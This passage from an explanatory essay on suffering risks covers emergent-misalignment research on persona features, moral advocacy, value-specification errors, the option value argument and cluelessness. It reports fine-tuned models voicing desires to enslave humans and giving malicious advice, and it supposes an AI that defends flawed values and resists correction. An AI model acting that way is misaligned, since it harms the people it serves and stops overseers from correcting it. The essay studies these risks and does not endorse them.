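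However, CLR's researchers reported in 2026 that later instructions resembling the one used in training can still bring out the unwanted trait. They found that they could largely prevent this by mixing in safe examples with a variety of ordinary instructions.

It is unclear how much of emergent misalignment the idea of personas explains. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the effect under a wide range of conditions, including when models learned by trial and error instead of from examples. But *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a result that does not fit a simple switch to a villainous character. The study used a questionnaire about moral values to compare ordinary models playing eight toxic characters with models that had learned to write insecure code. The toxic characters scored low on care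 and fairness, while the insecure-code models scored high on both, and their scores on the other moral values had also risen.

These experiments also provide little evidence so far about the traits that most concern the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Talk of enslaving humans and malicious advice are signs of general misbehaviour, which is different from a stable desire to make others suffer. CLR tested whether models became spiteful after training on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss, but had not published this research by the end of 2025. In July 2026, CLR announced that it would concentrate on malevolent personas.

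The researchers acknowledge that they are to some extent betting that the first very powerful AI systems will resemble today's. The future systems might have characters unlike any human's, or heavy training might produce the same traits whatever persona the model started with.

### Changing people's values first

Another approach is to improve the values of the people who will build and govern AI. Baumann, in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, gives several reasons this could work. One is that advocates might not need to persuade most of society. Few people care much about farmed animals, yet many countries require slaughterhouses to stun them before killing them, which prevents much suffering at little cost. A small minority who cared about all sentient beings might win similar concessions, especially if new technology made it easier to satisfy many values at once.

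Baumann also argues that advocacy depends less on predictions than most other work on the far future does. People working to reduce the risks of AI have to assume that AI will be a pivotal technology, and often need a fairly detailed idea of what will go wrong. Someone with better values can respond to dangers nobody has yet imagined. But the argument holds only if advocacy wins more supporters than opponents, better values lead to better actions, and human values have some influence on the future.

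The second assumption sometimes fails. Baumann notes that many animal rights advocates support preserving wilderness, where large numbers of animals suffer. Tomasik gives the example of "mercy releases", a religious practice of setting captive animals free. It has become a trade in which hunters trap birds for people to release, then trap them again. Tomasik believes that concern for animals reduces more suffering than it causes today, but is less confident that this will hold in a future where near misses are possible.

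Baumann's case for advocacy does not depend on value lock-in. Advocacy would be more urgent if some set of values were about to become permanent, but it could be worthwhile even if society's values later returned to where they started, because the people it persuaded might do something useful in the meantime, such as helping to shape advanced AI. Baumann also doubts that values always return to an equilibrium, since democracy, feminism and anti-racism all changed society's values on a large scale, at least partly through advocacy.

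In *Against Moral Advocacy*, Christiano objected that spreading values is often zero-sum. If one group promotes its values, others will promote opposing ones, and their efforts will cancel out. He concluded that people should refrain. Baumann replies that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites, since nobody wants to minimize total welfare. Someone who disagrees with effective altruists may lose nothing when more people join them, particularly if the recruits would otherwise have been selfish. Advocacy can also introduce people to arguments that help them work out what they believe. In politics, groups usually promote their own values first and look for a compromise later.

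The reply is more convincing for some values than for others. Persuading people to care about animals conflicts little with most other moral views. But Baumann also includes suffering-focused ethics among the values worth spreading, and its supporters can disagree sharply with people who want to fill space with happy beings. The two sides have much in common, but winning converts to one could still set back the other. Baumann is only mildly optimistic about advocacy. He tentatively thinks that shaping technology directly could achieve more, if someone can find a reliable way to do it, and suggests combining the two approaches by influencing the values of the people who develop the technology.

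### Mistakes that become permanent

Even if moral advocacy succeeded completely and everyone agreed on the right values, near misses would remain a danger. The worry about AI "aligned with flawed values" concerns which values people choose, whereas Tomasik's near misses come from errors in specifying those values in a machine. Goal preservation would make such an error worse, because the AI would defend a reversed or distorted version of the values as firmly as the correct one. As Tomasik notes, the AI would surely come to understand what its makers had meant, but it might not care.

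People can also acquire terrible values, but Tomasik thinks they are less likely to make an error as extreme as SignFlip, because basic human instincts would probably stop most people from wanting as much suffering as possible. He is not entirely reassured, since many Christians and Muslims have considered it just for most of humanity to suffer eternal torture.

Advocates of lock-in could answer that people could test an AI for decades before making its values permanent. Testing would probably expose a reversed sign quickly, provided the AI was not already powerful enough to resist correction. An error like the one in MisconfiguredMinds could survive much longer. To detect it, the testers would need to know whether the minds the AI had created were happy, and there is no agreed way to tell whether a digital mind feels anything.

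## Why keeping options open may not prevent the worst outcomes

If people cannot reliably choose good values and build them into a machine, they could delay permanent decisions. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill have both defended a version of this idea, called the option value argument, which holds that humanity should survive and keep its choices open because better-informed descendants can decide what to do, including whether humanity should continue.

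### The case for waiting

An asset has high option value when its owner might need it later and could not replace it. In the master's thesis *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, Rozendal (2019) grants that human civilization seems to fit this description. Nobody knows whether its influence on the future will be good, and extinction is close to irreversible. Another intelligent species might evolve while Earth remains habitable, but nobody could make that happen. But if humanity survives, MacAskill wrote in 2014, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct in the future", or, more realistically, of greatly reducing the population.

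The argument is strongest for people who are unsure which moral view is right. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide*, DiGiovanni roughly summarizes MacAskill's reasoning. Suppose someone's best guess is that preventing astronomical suffering matters most. If they work on human survival instead, they do somewhat less good by their current standards, but they give humanity time to reflect and perhaps discover moral priorities everyone now overlooks. If reflection confirms their guess, their descendants can decide not to settle space, or to settle it very carefully.

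Those descendants might also be better placed to decide. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggested that future people might have better values, understand better what space settlement would involve, and be more willing and able to act on moral reasons. People today reject many of their ancestors' moral views, and it would be surprising if moral change stopped now.

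### Who would be able to stop

The usual reply to the option value argument is that in the worst futures, nobody in control is both able and willing to stop. In a 2023 forum post, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a writer who posts as Winston argues that if the inhabitants of a dystopia could reflect carefully and agree to end it, their world would probably not have become a dystopia. Tomasik had already objected that the argument assumes future people will do the right thing.

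Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that to stop space settlement, people would have to resist strong economic incentives and coordinate well enough to prevent even one group from starting. Slightly better values or institutions would not be enough. But people who met these conditions would probably settle space fairly humanely anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI, and those agents would make worse decisions than people would today.

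Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, applies the same reasoning to downside-focused views, which hold that the main task for the long-term future is to prevent very bad outcomes. He argues that if people today work only on survival and leave moral philosophy to their descendants, those descendants will act on a downside-focused view only if thoughtful altruists end up in charge, which is when such action is least necessary. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events "unexpectedly pass a point of no return".

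Space settlement could itself be such a point. DiGiovanni warns that if settlers leave before humanity has reflected enough, the distances between their civilizations could make it very hard to coordinate on any moral priority. The option to stop would then be lost, even if many settlers were thoughtful and kind.

### How much the option could achieve

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters how suffering is distributed across possible futures. Suppose humanity survives into one of two futures. In the reflective future, which has a probability of 0.4 and contains 1 unit of suffering, people are able and willing to use their option to stop. In the uncontrolled future, which has a probability of 0.6 and contains 100 units, they are not. Expected suffering is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 100 = 60.4 units. Even if using that option prevented all the suffering in the reflective future, the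 expected total would fall by only 0.4 units, or less than 1 percent.

Now suppose that the reflective future has a probability of 0.9 and the uncontrolled one contains only 5 units of suffering. Expected suffering is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 units, and the option could avert up to 0.9 units, or 64 percent. The higher probability of reflection is not enough by itself to produce this result, because if the uncontrolled future still contained 100 units, the expected total would be 10.9 and the option could avert only about 8 percent. Defenders of the option therefore have to argue that uncontrolled futures are either very improbable or not much worse than reflective ones if they want to show that it would prevent much of the expected suffering.

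Under the first set of numbers, shifting one percentage point of probability from the uncontrolled future to the reflective one would avert 0.99 units of expected suffering, more than twice as much as the option to stop could. Effort may therefore be better spent on making that shift than on preserving the option to stop.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz made their own rough model, which counted good outcomes as well as bad ones. When they set the 90 percent confidence interval for the value of the future at −0.9 to 0.9, in arbitrary units, the option not to settle space was worth 0.07. They describe its value as "probably fairly moderate" and stress that it depends on a person's moral and empirical views.

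### Whether reflective people would want to stop

Even people who reflected carefully might not use the option to prevent suffering. One commenter under Winston's post feared that human-controlled futures could be terrible because many people have horrifying values. Such people might accept enormous suffering in exchange for enormous happiness, punish dissenters severely, or care more about free will than about preventing harm. The commenter compared their reflection to that of a paperclip-maximizing AI deciding at length whether its paperclips should be green or blue. Keeping options open appeals most to someone who will make the eventual choice personally, but humanity as a whole might choose the opposite of what that person wants.

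Tomasik similarly thinks that if people discovered a vast new source of computing power, most would use it to run many more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more hopeful. They argue that future people who care about moral reflection will probably share some of the values that people today would hold after reflection. They consider exactly opposed values unlikely because these are only a tiny part of the range of possible values. But they acknowledge that indifference can also have devastating side effects.

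Part of this disagreement is moral, so better forecasts would not settle it. Someone who thinks great happiness can outweigh terrible suffering may see nothing wrong with descendants who accept both. For someone with a suffering-focused view, the descendants' choice would make the option to stop even less useful. If the reflective future in the first calculation contained 20 units of suffering instead of 1, the option could in theory avert 8 of 68 expected units, or about 12 percent. But if people there had knowingly accepted that suffering for the sake of other goods, they would not want to stop.

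Tomasik sees value in the right kind of reflection. He imagines a process that considers every moral argument and lets people experience extreme suffering, under controlled conditions, to judge how bad it is. If reducing suffering were the most compelling moral view, participants would recognize this. He does not expect such a process to happen, because whoever takes control of the future may disregard everyone else's wishes.

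### What remains of the argument

Upside-focused views hold that the main task is to secure very good outcomes. Gloor rejects the claim that even a 1 to 20 percent credence in these views would make preventing extinction a top priority. He still thinks that option value makes survival quite a bit more important, and that option value becomes highly relevant once someone's credence in these views is reasonably large.

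He gives three reasons. Some risk of suffering would remain after a long period of reflection, so thoughtful descendants would still have useful work to do. They might also learn something that changes the priorities, such as that the suffering they could prevent is greater than the suffering they might cause. Finally, if many people adopted upside-focused views after reflection, that could be a sign that the future was better by those views' standards than it seems today.

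Tomasik offers a speculative example of such a discovery. He thinks there is perhaps a 10 percent chance that, after enough reflection, he would conclude that ordinary physical processes throughout much of the universe involve suffering. If future people reached that conclusion and could redesign the processes without sacrificing much else, most of them would probably agree to do it, but human extinction would rule this out.

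The critique also applies much less to the option to revise values. A later commenter asked Winston to change the post's title, because readers might conclude that trying to increase option value never works, when the post is about preventing extinction. The ability to stop later doesn't help in a future where nobody in power wants to use it, but measures that keep values open to revision now might prevent such a future.

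Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that governments could agree to slow the development of AGI, temporarily ban the settlement of space, and write clauses into major treaties that would require later governments to reauthorize them. In the calculation above, such measures would be meant to reduce the 0.6 probability of an uncontrolled future.

Delay also has risks. Another commenter pointed out that keeping options open leaves open the possibility of losing control. Winston also doubts that preventing an undesirable lock-in is always good, because the lock-in might have prevented something worse. For instance, a dull and unjust world government might have kept a sadistic one from taking power.

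### Improving the future instead of preventing it

Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets whose prizes are possible futures, a few of them utopian and others full of suffering on an unprecedented scale. One can also try to improve the prizes by making the future better if humanity survives, an approach that Winston and Tomasik both recommend.

Tomasik's main proposal is compromise. He thinks settling space would probably increase suffering, but he expects that trying to stop it would require extreme measures and almost certainly fail. The people who keep developing the technology will eventually hold most of the world's power, and they will tend to be those who most want to settle space. He would let them settle space if they gave more weight to preventing suffering, for example by agreeing not to spread wildlife or run simulations of suffering minds.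 Opponents of settlement would give up a tiny chance of getting everything they want for a much better chance of getting a significant part of it. They would also benefit if Tomasik is wrong and settlement reduces suffering, which he considers about 30 percent likely.

Tomasik supports this with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or exploit each other. In tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, the most successful strategies never exploited the other player first, although they did retaliate. Tomasik therefore thinks that people who want to reduce suffering should begin by cooperating and, if the other side makes no concessions, withdraw only temporarily. For example, donors on opposite sides could cancel their competing contributions and fund a project they both support. He resisted the case for cooperation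 until the researcher Carl Shulman persuaded him.

The analogy with repeated games is weakest for lock-in. Players cooperate partly because they expect to meet again, but a group that had permanently secured its power would no longer need anyone's goodwill. A compromise would have to bind that group before it secured its power, perhaps through the goals of the AI systems it relied on, and Tomasik does not explain how to do this.

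The broader measures DiGiovanni discusses in the *Beginner's guide* include moral advocacy, promoting norms against actions that risk immense suffering, and reducing political polarization. Less polarization would make compromise easier, so a minority that cared about powerless beings could win concessions. People could also build up knowledge for later generations, who will understand the dangers better but have less time to prepare. This last measure has the same weakness as the option value argument, because the knowledge will help only if people who want to prevent suffering still have some influence.

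### Why they reject raising extinction risk

Winston explicitly rejects any suggestion of increasing the risk of extinction, though someone might conclude that extinction would be better than survival that leads to terrible suffering. Tomasik argues that even less extreme confrontation would backfire. Most people already care about preventing suffering, and he fears that aggressive tactics could make "suffering reducers" a despised group, much as the Unabomber's attacks tarnished other critics of technology. He thinks cooperation is arguably the only approach that would do more good than harm.

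Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that human extinction might not leave the universe empty. Aliens, a later species on Earth or an uncontrolled AI could settle space instead, and they might be less compassionate than humans. This matters most to pessimists, since anyone who expects human settlement to be bad has reason to expect settlement by less humane beings to be worse. As in Tomasik's comparison with aliens, much depends on how likely others are to settle space.

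A failed attempt to cause human extinction could also do great harm. Many disasters that could kill everyone are much more likely to leave survivors, whose societies might be less stable and less cooperative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that work to prevent extinction often promotes peace and international coordination. They conclude that such work is good in expectation on most of the moral views they consider and roughly neutral on some, though they think option value adds little to the case for it. Moral uncertainty is also a reason not to cause extinction, because nobody could reverse it if it proved to be a mistake.

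### A similar priority without a focus on suffering

MacAskill now also gives great weight to the quality of the future. In Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), he puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80 percent but expects a surviving civilization to achieve less than 10 percent of the value of the best feasible futures. If both estimates are right, there is more room to improve the future than to increase the chance of having one. He thinks improving the future is also more neglected.

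*Beyond Existential Risk* challenges Bostrom's rule that people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. In one example, terrorists have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone with biological weapons this century. A strong world government would eliminate the danger, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5 percent less valuable for as long as it lasted. If the future without this government is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, refusing to create it has an expected value of 0.99 and creating it 0.95, but following Bostrom's rule would still mean creating it.

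Forethought thinks lock-in is at least as likely as extinction this century, and recommends both avoiding bad lock-ins and improving any that occur. It also thinks different groups may divide space among themselves, in which case giving people with better values a slightly larger share would make the long-term future slightly better. This somewhat supports Tomasik's view that partial influence is worth bargaining for.

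Their reasons differ, though. MacAskill mainly worries that humanity will miss out on an extraordinarily good future. A peaceful civilization with no suffering and only modest happiness might fall far short by his standard, whereas Tomasik could regard it as a great success. The two could cooperate to delay an authoritarian lock-in and still disagree about whether to fill other galaxies with people.

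### Whether anyone can tell what would help

All these recommendations assume that people can predict which actions reduce the risk of astronomical suffering. Critics object that the long-term effects depend on too many unknown factors, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. Over time, a small improvement today might grow, disappear, or make things worse.

DiGiovanni doubts that work on AI alignment reliably reduces the risk of astronomical suffering. DiGiovanni notes that it could prevent an uncontrolled AI from running vast numbers of suffering minds and give people more time to think about space settlement. But it could also help a malevolent person control powerful AI, make a near miss more likely, or enable people to spread sentient life without preventing the suffering involved.

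In a forum post in June 2025, DiGiovanni argued that existing approaches to choosing between causes are not robust to "unawareness", which means never having thought of some possibilities. People cannot allow for a possibility they have never thought of by giving it a low probability or widening a margin of error. This problem is especially serious for suffering risks if Baumann is right that most of them may be dangers nobody has yet imagined.

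The main reply to cluelessness relies on persistent states, such as permanent rule by an AI with fixed goals. Suppose the world could soon enter one of two such states, one of them is much more likely to lead to astronomical suffering, and some action would predictably make the less dangerous one more likely. People would then need to forecast only the events that lead into the two states, perhaps over a few decades, and not the effects of their action over millions of years. DiGiovanni set out this reply in 2023 and acknowledged that it may still be very hard to tell which state is more dangerous.

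Unawareness of possible outcomes also causes the most trouble when people compare a permanent world government with a divided world. A permanent world government might prevent wars between AI systems, but it might also make indifference to animals permanent. To decide which world would be safer, people would have to weigh those dangers against each other and against everything else that might happen in either world over millions of years, including things nobody has thought of.
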